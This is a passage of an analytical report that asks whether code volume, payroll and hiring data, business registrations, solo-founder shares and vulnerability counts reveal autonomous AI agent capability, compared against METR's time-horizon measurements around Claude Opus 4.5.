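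Evidence from book publishing suggests that output can rise sharply without agents. Demirer and colleagues cite work by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. A person can produce a bad book by pasting together chapters from a chatbot. Anyone who treated the count of new books as a sign of autonomous capability would have concluded that AI had it well before agents could do long tasks.

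Falling prices can cause the same thing in software. Malo and colleagues found that the cheapest way to solve at least 60% of the exercises in Aider, a coding benchmark, cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 eight months later. More people will publish software at the lower price even if the best model gets no better.

The Craft suite is the most impressive recent example of code volume. In the autumn of 2026 a group of programmers and their agents set out to recreate 12 well-known programs, including Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD. After 12 days they had 2.6 million lines of code and 11,760 commits, and at least 61% of the commits named an AI co-author. Each program came with a file telling agents to work autonomously and to ask a person only about licences, publishing or passwords. The project's own roadmaps still list nine of the programs as early test versions and the other three as even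 less finished, and rate the typical program as 50% ready for real work. The volume is evidence of capability, since programmers could hardly have written so much by hand in 12 days, but it shows much less capability than the line count alone would suggest.

### The winter of 2025–2026

The best test so far of whether real-world signs or benchmarks come first began on November 24, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. A month earlier Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer who once led AI at Tesla, had called agents slop and said they needed another decade. In late December he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", in a post that *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* quoted the same day. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reported that by January he was giving most of his programming instructions in English and had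 noticed that his ability to write code by hand was fading. In February he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced.

Wiblin recalls tens of thousands of programmers saying over December that they could now leave Claude to do significant projects alone. On January 4 the programmer Simon Willison called the November models an inflection point. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) looked back from May on nearly four decades of programming and realised that the last of it done by hand was in late 2025. Fowler hadn't noticed at the time, so personal testimony can have a reporting delay too.

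METR's score also came out in December. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest METR had recorded. That was about twice the horizon of GPT-5, which was released in August. The rise was only slightly faster than the existing trend.

The score was also hard to interpret. At 80% reliability the horizon was just 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, and METR attributed the upper limit of its estimate, over 20 hours, to a shortage of test data. Commenters on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* noted that the suite had 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range where most of the year's progress had occurred. The model solved a quarter of the tasks of two to four hours and about half of those of four to 16 hours, although one would expect it to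 do worse on longer tasks.

The usefulness of agents can change suddenly even when the underlying trend is steady. Wiblin's explanation is that agents string many steps together, and their chance of a mistake at each step fell far enough for delegation to save time. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such jobs. Halving its error rate, so that it gets each step right 99.5% of the time, raises that to 61%.

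METR's score and the programmers' reports became public in the same month. The score measured the size of the improvement, and the reports showed when it began to matter. After METR's first trial, reports like these deserve some suspicion. But a claim that an agent finished a project alone is easier to check than a feeling of being faster, and Karpathy was reversing a view he had published two months before.

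The public counts arrived later. The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike*, online by late January, reports that new iPhone apps in December were up 60% on the previous December, compared with 24% for 2025 as a whole. That yearly figure is lower than the 30% in Tilley's report. The count therefore appeared about a month after METR's score, and Tilley's first-quarter figure could not appear before April. GitHub saw the change sooner from inside the company. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* (2026) reports that GitHub began planning for ten times its capacity in October and was planning for thirty times by February. Chip rental prices also moved that winter.

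The counts also rose too early to be a reliable sign of autonomous capability. New repositories and merged pull requests on GitHub rose above their old trend around the start of 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown and most of a year before Karpathy changed his mind. Supervised tools were already making code easier to produce, which was enough to raise the counts.

Commits did respond to capability when Demirer and colleagues followed a fixed group of developers. They tracked those who had taken up Claude Code within three weeks of its release, so that newcomers couldn't change the mix. The gain in these developers' commits declined and then settled while earlier Opus models were the best available, and rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose tool kept the same underlying model throughout, showed no such rise. Other research they cite found that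 after the late-2025 releases, users of the code editor Cursor sent its agent 44% more messages a week, with the increase concentrated in complex tasks.

This is the closest thing in the software records to a distinctive sign of autonomous AI capability. The public first saw it on May 27, 2026, six months after the model's release, although the commits had been public all along. Anyone who followed the same few thousand developers every week could have had a usable chart by February, about when METR published its 12-hour estimate for the next model.

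## Payroll and hiring records

Counts of code can show that people are using agents, and payroll records could show that firms need fewer people as a result. Payroll changes should come later, though, because a firm rarely cuts its hiring until it trusts a new tool.

Suppose a firm employs 100 support clerks, and 20 of them leave in a normal year. It finds that an agent can do part of the work, so it replaces only half of the leavers. Its job adverts halve almost immediately. Its hires halve a month or two later, once it has filled the posts it had already advertised. Headcount falls by less than 1% a month and is 10% lower after a year. Unemployment rises only if the ten people who would have got those jobs can't find others. Young people lose out first because they depend on new openings.

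Adverts should therefore give the earliest sign, but they are noisy. Research by Wiles and Horton suggests that AI itself leads employers to advertise jobs they have less intention of filling. Adverts also respond to interest rates. Lodefalk (2026) describes a widely shared chart in which US job openings fall by more than 30% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while share prices rise by more than 70%. The chart can't separate the effect of AI, which people suspected, from that of interest rates, which had begun to rise in March 2022.

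### Delays and revisions

The examples below come from releases by the payroll company ADP (2026), summaries of official American statistics by the staffing firms Kelly Services and Kelly Education, and the Canaries study discussed later.

| Record | When the public could read it | Revisions and other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Official count of job openings | July's figure in early September | the same release revised June's figure |
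| Official count of jobs | about a week after the month ends | by August, May's growth had gone from 129,000 jobs to 63,000, and June's from 57,000 to 20,000 |
| ADP payroll data | August's total on September 2 | July's growth went from 44,000 jobs to 46,000 |
| Monthly household survey | a few weeks after the month | very few people in any narrow group |
| Yearly household survey | in August 2026 the latest wave covered 2024 | the Census Bureau changed its weights for 2024 |

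Statisticians also correct the official job count once a year. The preliminary correction removed 818,000 jobs in 2024 and 79,000 in 2026, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. ADP's data seem to come out fastest and need the least revision, but they cover only its clients.

### How researchers measure AI exposure

A payroll file doesn't record whether software did part of somebody's work, so researchers start from the occupation. AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already used for. The most common measure comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They took the tasks that a US government database lists for each occupation and had GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each one takes. In simplified form, the score is

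β = (E1 + ½·E2) / N

where *E1* is the number of tasks that a model could speed up this much by itself, *E2* is the number for which it would also need extra software, and *N* is the number of tasks in the occupation. An occupation with 20 tasks, six of the first kind and eight of the second, scores 0.5.

Researchers then sort occupations into five groups by score. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed. Software developers and customer service representatives are also in the top group, while home health aides are near the bottom.

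A newer measure, the Anthropic Economic Index, uses conversations with Claude. It estimates the share that concern each occupation's tasks, and separates conversations in which the user hands over the task from those in which the user and the model work on it together. This is closer to actual use, but it covers only one company's customers. Neither measure shows whether a particular employer uses AI.

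### The Canaries study

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. They found no economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

The exception was workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure compares the two:

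0.89 / 1.10 − 1 ≈ −19%

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

As with the support clerks, the gap between exposed and other occupations opened through hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. *AI and the Job Market* (Lorica, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Canada, where people in highly exposed work have become much less likely to find a job than people in unexposed work, while the two groups still leave jobs at similar rates. Base pay in the ADP data barely changed, but those data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the highly paid exposed jobs.

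A gap of this size is nearly invisible in national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in ADP's sample in November 2022, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. A gap of 21 percentage points among those exposed young workers is about 0.9% of all jobs in the sample, or 0.02% a month over 43 months. The Canaries study is therefore compatible with the Budget Lab at Yale University's tracker, which covers the whole workforce. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, cite that tracker as evidence that displacement has not yet appeared in aggregate data. Both findings fit the survey in which nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment.

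### What else could explain the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. They tested several rival explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusting for other differences between occupations. The table gives the gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points.

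| Adjusted for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| share of college graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| all three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates seem to explain little of the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. But the measure of sensitivity to rates is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects firms that make goods, so it may miss how expensive borrowing affected software companies and banks.

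Over-hiring during the pandemic explains part of the decline in young workers' employment in exposed jobs. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, that employment rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed that rise by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, so something else must account for them. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or computer occupations.

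Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Adjusting for it cuts the gap by half or more, and with all three adjustments neither estimate is clearly different from zero. Graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling. Or AI may replace the kind of knowledge people learn from courses and textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The study doesn't show which is right. Exposed occupations with few graduates also lost young workers, so education is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

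Some of the divergence came too early for AI to have caused it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the figures monthly, reports that with the broadest controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and attributes earlier declines to causes other than AI. Census Bureau research by Tucker found that early-career hiring fell in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, but Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) notes that some of those trends may predate the release.

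The Canaries result also depends on the sample. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the top and bottom groups was 13.2 points in ADP's data but 2.2 points in the yearly household survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The gaps are similar in professional services, information and finance (23 points in ADP's data and 21 in the survey) and differ most in education, health and public administration. Part of the difference comes from the survey's new weights, since the survey's gap is 4.7 points without weights. I would trust the Canaries result for white-collar industries but not for the economy as a whole.

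Earlier versions of the study emphasized a different estimate, based on regressions that compare exposed and unexposed jobs inside the same firm. In the August 2025 version, the shortfall for the most exposed group was about 11%. The same method applied to the current data gives about 5%, which is no longer statistically significant, although the estimate for the second most exposed group held up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer the simple ratio because it needs no modelling choices. That is a fair reason, but the ratio is also the measure most easily distorted by problems that happened to hit the firms where young graduates work.

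### How large an effect a household survey could detect

The obvious check is the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 American households every month. Its weakness is the number of people in any narrow group. If a random sample contains *n₀* such people in one month and *n₁* in a later one, chance alone moves the change between them by roughly

noise ≈ √(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

The survey includes between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 each month. If it includes 36 in each of two months, the standard deviation of the change between them is 24%, which fits the swings of 20% or more that Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw in the data. To trigger an alarm set at three standard deviations, the number of young developers would have to fall by about 70%. Waiting a year to average the data lowers this threshold only to about 40%, because the survey interviews each household four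 months in a row, so twelve months contain only about three fresh samples.

Pooling all exposed occupations works better. Suppose the survey reaches 50,000 employed people a month, in the same proportions as ADP's sample. About 2,100 of them would be young workers in exposed jobs and 1,600 young workers in other jobs. The noise in the ratio between the two groups, from one month to another, is

√(2/2,100 + 2/1,600) ≈ 4.7%

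so the alarm goes off at a shortfall of about 14%. The real threshold is somewhat higher, since the survey samples neighbours together. ADP's shortfall reached 15% in July 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT, so the survey might just have caught it then, if the national gap was as large as ADP's. If it was as small as the yearly survey suggests, the monthly one would have caught nothing. ADP's own sample has around 190,000 young workers in exposed jobs, which puts the same noise at about half a percent. Its readers have to worry about rival causes far more than about chance.

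### Danish firms that adopted AI

Exposure scores can't show whether the firms that stopped hiring were the ones using AI. Danish researchers can check by linking surveys on AI use to government records of every job.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations exposed to AI, from accounting to teaching. They compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that hadn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. Through December 2024 they found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects above 2%. But even without encouragement from their employer, about 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, and 85% of users said they put the time they saved into other parts of their job.

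The relative employment of young Danes in exposed occupations fell, as it did in the United States. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. This is the strongest evidence against attributing the Canaries gap to AI, at least up to the end of 2024.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), from the Danish central bank, used later data and reached a different result. It followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. Relative to non-adopters, these firms were 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. The whole gap came from reduced hiring at firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Employment in exposed occupations was 25% below trend, against 7% in other occupations. Wages didn't respond.

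One weakness is that the path assumes adopters would have kept growing at their earlier rate. If they had been growing four points a year faster than other firms before 2023 and then grew only as fast as those firms, they would be 11% below the path after three years, whatever caused the slowdown. The concentration of the shortfall in exposed occupations counts against this explanation, because an ordinary slowdown should have hit the other jobs about as hard.

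The two studies partly conflict. The central bank's gap was already 6% about when Humlum and Vestergaard's data end, so the extra year of data can't explain the conflict. Small firms may account for some of the difference. The central bank's survey also asks about AI in general, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard asked about chatbots. Either way, the effect hasn't appeared in the national figures, although 59% of Danish firms now use AI, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026). According to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, thought that the people adopters would otherwise have hired had found jobs elsewhere.

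### Call centres

Call centres should be among the first workplaces to shrink, since much of their work is short conversations about known problems. Lorica reports that call-centre employment in several countries is well below its historical trend, but cautions that the effects of AI in this period are hard to separate from those of higher interest rates, remote work and the slowdown in technology.

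The Philippines, which handles calls for much of the English-speaking world, appears to contradict this because its outsourcing industry has kept growing. But that industry also does back-office work, and companies may still be moving jobs there from richer countries. Employment in the industry can therefore rise even if AI is reducing the number of people needed for the same work.

Even a clear fall in payroll or hiring numbers would be weak evidence of autonomous capability. A chatbot that handles a refund without human help replaces a few minutes of work, and a model can do that long before it can be trusted with a week-long project.

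### Telling agents from assistants

The same problem affects the Canaries gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment growth for young workers has lagged behind that for older workers since the start of 2023. Agents could barely do useful work then, so autonomous capability didn't start the slowdown.

If agents had added to the shortfall later, it should have grown faster once they became useful. Instead, its growth slowed from about 0.47 points a month between November 2022 and July 2025 to about 0.36 points a month between July 2025 and June 2026, a period that includes the winter when programmers began to delegate whole projects to agents.

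Several other features would distinguish agents from tools that merely help:

- Age. An assistant saves a senior employee from needing a junior one, but somebody still has to check the work. Agents that needed no checking would threaten the checkers too. So far the dashboard has only muted signs of a gap among workers up to age 34, and none among older ones.
- Departures. A firm can absorb an assistant by leaving posts empty. If agents could do whole jobs, more firms would have a reason to dismiss people, and separations would rise in exposed occupations. They have fallen.
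- Output. Headcount would have to fall while the firm's output held steady or grew. Payroll data can't show this without sales figures from the same firms.
- Delegation. Employment should fall most where people hand tasks over completely. Here there is some evidence: among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of delegated use, and the effect shrank with age. But a delegated task in these data may be a two-minute translation.

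Firms that started using agents in early 2026 may not have adjusted yet. If they follow the same schedule as the Danish adopters, they will be about 6% below their path in early 2028. METR measured the same generation of models within weeks of its release, so payroll records probably lag METR's measurements of this capability by around two years.

### The Brussels ranking

In June 2026 the European Policy Centre and the Open Markets Institute brought economists, civil servants and campaigners to a workshop in Brussels to rank the labour-market signs that the EU should watch. Goodger and Wierzbicka report the four that participants gave the highest priority:

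- changes in vacancies for junior staff
- AI exposure and adoption across occupations
- changes in the structure of firms that AI has caused
- the share of GDP that goes to workers

Junior vacancies should change first, but they are also the most easily affected by interest rates. The labour share moves slowly and for many reasons, so it is more useful for confirming an effect afterwards than for warning of one. Changes in firm structure, such as fewer layers of staff to check work, would best distinguish the effects of AI agents from those of assistants, but someone would have to show that AI caused them. Participants warned that the four signs differ greatly in reliability.

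Goodger and Wierzbicka also objected that evidence on adoption comes almost entirely from self-reports by people and businesses. AI companies hold the usage data, and they benefit when the public assumes that AI in the workplace is inevitable. Goodger and Wierzbicka want the EU to require these companies to give researchers access to the data, and to set up a unit in the European Commission's employment department that publishes live dashboards instead of occasional reports.

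## Business registrations and small firms

Existing firms adjust their payrolls slowly, but a new firm can use agents from its first day. A firm's first employees typically build the product, answer customers and keep the books. If agents could do that work, more people could afford to start firms, fewer of those firms would hire anyone, and revenue per worker would rise. In the electrical and computing eras, new firms appeared long before the productivity gains.

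Agents can affect registrations only through the people who file them. An American business needs an Employer Identification Number to pay staff. Since May 2019 the federal application form has required the personal tax number of a responsible person, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026). The count therefore doesn't show how many agents a founder uses.

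### What the Census Bureau counts

The bureau counts these applications every week and publishes more detail every month. It separates out a "high-propensity" group that is more likely to hire, made up of corporations, firms that say they are hiring or give a date for their first wages, and firms in certain industries, such as restaurants. Years later, tax records show which applicants paid wages within four or eight quarters.

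The October figures below come from the bureau's November 12 release, as reported by Duprey (2026) in *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*.

| Series | October 2026 | When the public can read it |
|---|---|---|
| All applications | 501,609 | weekly counts within about 11 days, monthly ones within two weeks |
| Likely to hire | 144,314 | within two weeks of the month's end |
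| Gave a date for first wages | 34,131 | within two weeks |
| Projected to hire within four quarters | 27,867 | within two weeks |
| Really hired within four quarters | unknown | more than three years after the application |

Only the last row would test the prediction about hiring. As of March 2026, the bureau had actual outcomes for applications filed through December 2022. It adds a year of outcomes every year, so in early 2029 it should be able to report on applications filed in December 2025, just after Claude Opus 4.5 came out.

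Until then, only the projection is available. It comes from a statistical model that estimates how likely each applicant is to hire, which it has to learn from earlier applicants. If founders who would once have hired two people now use agents instead, but fill in the form the same way, the projection won't fall until their tax records reach the model. October's projection is 5.6% of applications, compared with the average of 10.2% since 2005 that Finder reports. That drop is mostly due to a change in the mix of applicants.

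Changes in definition can also move the figures. On February 11, 2026, when it released its January figures, the bureau removed applications linked to internet sales from the likely-to-hire group. Before the change, FRED, the data site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, showed 197,091 likely-to-hire applications for September 2025, up 16% from August. The current table shows 140,816, almost unchanged from August. An observer in late 2025 could easily have mistaken a rise in applications from online sellers for a rise in businesses likely to hire.

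### The surge that began in 2020

FRED's *High-Propensity Business Applications* goes back to 2004, long enough to test the alarms described earlier. In 2018 and 2019, applications from businesses likely to hire averaged about 110,700 a month, with a standard deviation of about 2,700. An alarm set three standard deviations above that average, at roughly 118,700, would have gone off in June 2020. The count reached 184,256 in July 2020. It has been above the alarm level in every month since June 2020 except December 2020.

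AI did not start the pandemic surge in business applications. Decker and Haltiwanger (2023), in *Surging Business Formation in the Pandemic*, found that applications rose most in industries tied to pandemic changes in work and daily life, and that the rise was closely connected to people quitting their jobs. Haltiwanger, in *Entrepreneurship During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that online and other non-store retail accounted for a third of the early surge.

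Most of the applications were not junk, either. Decker and Haltiwanger found that the industries and places with the largest rises in applications later had large rises in new employers, which created a notable number of jobs. An observer who waited for hiring data could therefore have ruled out spam, but would not have learned what caused the rise in applications.

The pandemic surge is a harder kind of noise than that in the worked example, where each month's error was independent of the last, because it was a step up that lasted for years. A cumulative sum based on the 2019 level would have kept growing, and an observer who reset the usual level would have had to guess when the surge was over. Even the Richmond Fed found this difficult. O'Trakoun (2026) recalls in *Application Accepted* that the data in January 2025 suggested the boom might be ending, but it then picked up again.

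### What changed in 2025 and 2026

| Period | All applications per month | Likely to hire per month | Likely to hire, share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 292,000 | 111,000 | 38% |
| 2021 | 451,000 | 154,000 | 34% |
| 2023 | 457,000 | 153,000 | 34% |
| 2024 | 434,000 | 142,000 | 33% |
| 2025 | 468,000 | 139,000 | 30% |
| October 2026 | 502,000 | 144,000 | 29% |

The yearly totals come from FRED's *Business Applications* and the average for 2018–2019 from Duprey. The pandemic raised the figures in both columns. Since 2021, likely-to-hire applications have fallen by about 6%, while all other applications have risen by about 20%. If agents were replacing early employees, one would expect more firms and a smaller share of them hiring.

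Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reported research by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which found that applications for one-person businesses had risen by more than 20% since early 2025. Nearly half of the growth came from industries that use AI heavily, such as technology, finance and professional services. But part of the rise seems to come from tax changes that led people selling on sites like Etsy and eBay to register formally. Online sellers probably also cause much of the month-to-month movement. In February 2026, retail applications fell by about 32,000, more than the national total did.

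The timing of the rise in business applications doesn't support agents as the cause. Duprey gives 385,555 applications for January 2025 and 513,819 for that September, so the steepest rise came before the winter when programmers began delegating whole projects. Applications in October 2026 were slightly below the September 2025 level, after a peak of 575,501 in July. Duprey calls AI the most likely reason for the boom, but also thinks that people who feel insecure in their jobs are cheaply setting up a second income. That could happen without AI, since people did the same in 2020.

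In a survey by the payroll company Gusto, 60% of new owners had used AI to help launch their business in 2025, three-quarters of them to develop ideas and about half for administrative or legal tasks. But Gusto's *2026 New Business Formation* (2026) also reports that owners who didn't plan to hire ranked AI low among their reasons, below uncertain demand. If AI agents were replacing first employees, AI should have ranked higher.

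A large change in software would also barely show in the national total. Information businesses, the category that includes software publishers, filed about 11,000 of February's 496,000 applications. If those filings doubled, the total would rise by about 2%, far less than its usual monthly swings. An observer looking for signs of agents would do better to follow that industry separately.

### Solo founders

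Private companies that serve startups have quicker and more detailed records, but each covers only its own customers. Carta, which helps startups track who owns their shares, reports in its *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026) that about 36% of startups formed on its platform in 2025 had a solo founder, up from 31% in 2024. The figure for Stripe Atlas, a service for incorporating companies online, was 63% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Solo Founders (2026). CTech reports nearly 25% for customers of altshare, another share-management company, in the same quarter.

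Estimates of the share of founders who work alone range from a quarter to 63%, a gap so wide that it must come from differences in which founders each company counts. Carta and altshare probably undercount solo founders, because one without investors has no shares to divide and little reason to pay for software that tracks them. Atlas counts founders on the day they incorporate, including those who will give up within a month. Each company's trend is more useful than its level, but a platform that becomes cheaper or better known among hobbyists will show a rising solo share even if founders in general haven't changed.

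The trend also began too early for AI to have started it. Carta's *Solo Founders Report 2025* (2025) puts the share of startups with a solo founder at 23.7% in 2019, and the share has doubled over ten years. It rose five points between 2024 and 2025, compared with an average of about 1.5 points a year before that, which is suggestive but only one year of data. Among startups that raised venture funding on Carta, teams of two were still the most common.

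The quality of solo work hasn't kept up with its quantity. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) covers 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, where people present new digital products and others vote on them. Launches rose by 40% between 2022 and 2023. By 2025, launches by solo makers had grown nearly 90% more than launches by teams. However, 97% of solo products had no update within a year, up from 95.1% before ChatGPT, and teams' share of the daily top ten rose from 50% to 53%.

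Kim and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved from launching a product to developing it. This agrees with the weak-link arithmetic for code, although their data stop in July 2025, before agents could do much development alone. If agents could now maintain and improve a product without help, the share of abandoned products should fall. That share would be a better sign than the number of launches, but it takes a year to observe.

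### Firms built around AI

The best-known case is Base44, a tool that builds software from a description in plain language. Maor Shlomo, who had previously built a company of more than 100 people, made it in four months without employees. Fortune (2026) reports that it took in nearly $1.5 million within a month of its launch in February 2025 and that the website company Wix bought it for $80 million by June. Base44 shows that such a firm is possible, but Shlomo had seven years of experience, and nobody knows how many similar attempts failed.

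Studies of many firms find smaller effects:

- Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared startups built around AI with others of the same industry and age. The AI-native ones had 25% fewer staff, with fewer managers and entry-level workers, and similar valuations. That makes them worth about a third more per employee. But a valuation is what investors expect, and investors in these years were unusually keen on AI.
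- Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, followed 94,789 American startups. Those whose work was fully exposed to AI cut staff by 8% within two quarters of ChatGPT's release. The average startup had 11 employees and an exposure of 31%, so if the effect scales with exposure, it lost about a quarter of one job. More exposed firms were also likelier to reach the top quarter for sales per employee. Markets with more exposure gained 6% more startups, which left total employment about the same.
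- Bowen (2026), in *Leaner Startups, More Founders*, used Gusto's payroll records. Firms that started in 2024 in information and professional services had about 6% fewer staff after a year than those that started in 2023, and 16% fewer in the San Francisco Bay Area. Other industries showed no clear change.
- Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder*, compared neighbourhoods within Chinese cities. Those where somebody had filed an AI patent before 2020 gained more new firms after ChatGPT, equal to 6.0% of all new firms in the country. Only small firms increased, and founding teams shrank.

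Bowen regards the 6% as a lower bound because falling interest rates should have encouraged hiring. That seems too confident. Rates began to fall only in late 2024, so many of these firms spent most of their first year with expensive credit, and comparing two years can't separate the effect of AI from a longer trend towards smaller firms.

The larger problem is that Gupta and colleagues found job cuts by mid-2023 and the Chinese data end in 2024, so chatbots and assistants were enough to make firms leaner. A lean firm is therefore weak evidence that its agents work alone. To suggest autonomy, the change would have to speed up noticeably among firms that started in 2026.

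Small firms may also be a temporary sign. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate an AI's competence at tasks from its ability to coordinate with others. In their illustrative model, the most productive number of workers in a firm, human or AI, is

m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where *c* measures how well the members work together. At 0.75, the value they give human specialists, the best size is six. At 0.9 it is 16.5, and as *c* approaches 1 it grows without limit. The numbers are only an example, but the direction matters. Agents that are skilled but poor at teamwork would favour tiny firms, while agents that coordinated very well could favour a few enormous ones with hardly any people in them. New registrations might then fall just as autonomous capability became most important. Revenue per human worker would rise in both cases.

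### A trial of AI advice in Kenya

Unlike these studies, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned AI to firms. The trial ran from May to November 2023 with 640 small business owners in Kenya, in trades such as food, farming and car washing. Half of the owners got a GPT-4 business adviser that answered them over WhatsApp. Four in five had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

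The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the difference seems to have come from which suggestions they followed.

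The adviser couldn't act on its own, so the trial is weak evidence about autonomous capability. It does show that an owner's judgement can be the limiting factor, and that an average can hide large effects. If half of a country's small firms lost 10% of their revenue and the other half gained 15%, average revenue would rise by 2.5%, which could look like an ordinary year, but the gap between good and bad firms would be much easier to see.

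### The most telling ratio

The share of applicants likely to hire is the quickest ratio to calculate, but a tax rule for online sellers can change it as much as agents can. Revenue per worker in new firms is better, because a firm that exists only on paper has no revenue. The calculation has to count the founder as a worker, since a solo firm would otherwise have no workers to divide by. It also has to subtract the firm's payments to suppliers from its revenue because, as Walker points out in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*, startups are replacing salaries with bills for AI use.

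Suppose a firm has revenue of $2 million and ten workers who cost $100,000 each. It replaces five of them with $500,000 of AI services. Revenue per worker doubles from $200,000 to $400,000, although profit is unchanged. Subtracting the AI bill from revenue first gives $300,000 per worker, which is still a 50% rise. The adjusted figure therefore reflects the work the agents did without making them look cheaper than the workers they replaced.

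Researchers should compare firms of the same age and publish the spread as well as the average, since the Kenyan result suggests that the best founders would gain first. Tax authorities have the necessary records, and a payroll company that also handled its customers' bookkeeping would have them sooner. Bowen's report came out in April 2026, about four months after the last of the firms started in 2024 completed their first year. On the same schedule, the figure for firms that started in December 2025 would appear around April 2027, about 16 months after METR published its score for Opus 4.5. Measuring firms at three months instead of twelve would produce a figure by about July 2026, but few firms earn much in their first three months.

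## Cyber incidents and vulnerability records

Unlike a founder who hands a business to agents, a hacker needs no customers, licence or employer's approval, and a successful break-in pays at once. Hackers can also tolerate far more failure. Some employers would want an agent to succeed 98% of the time before relying on it, but an agent that breaks into 5% of the companies it tries has a 99.4% chance of getting into at least one of every hundred, if the attempts are independent. Defenders have to be more careful. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks they can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

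The response delay should therefore be short, but the record is hard to interpret. Many victims don't report attacks, and some never discover them. Attackers also hide their tools. Defenders use the same models to look for vulnerabilities in their own software, so a jump in known vulnerabilities may reflect better defense.

### Published flaws

Publicly disclosed security flaws usually get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The security company VulnCheck's count for 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

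FIRST, an association of security teams, forecast 66,000 CVEs for 2026. That forecast provides an estimate of how fast the count would have risen without agents, which observers usually have to guess for themselves. The total passed 66,000 in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September*, and by mid-November it was about 70% above where it would have been if the forecast were spread evenly over the year. The excess built up during the year. Google's researchers counted 5,045 new CVEs in January, fewer than the 5,500 a month that the forecast implied, and 10,740 in August, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026).

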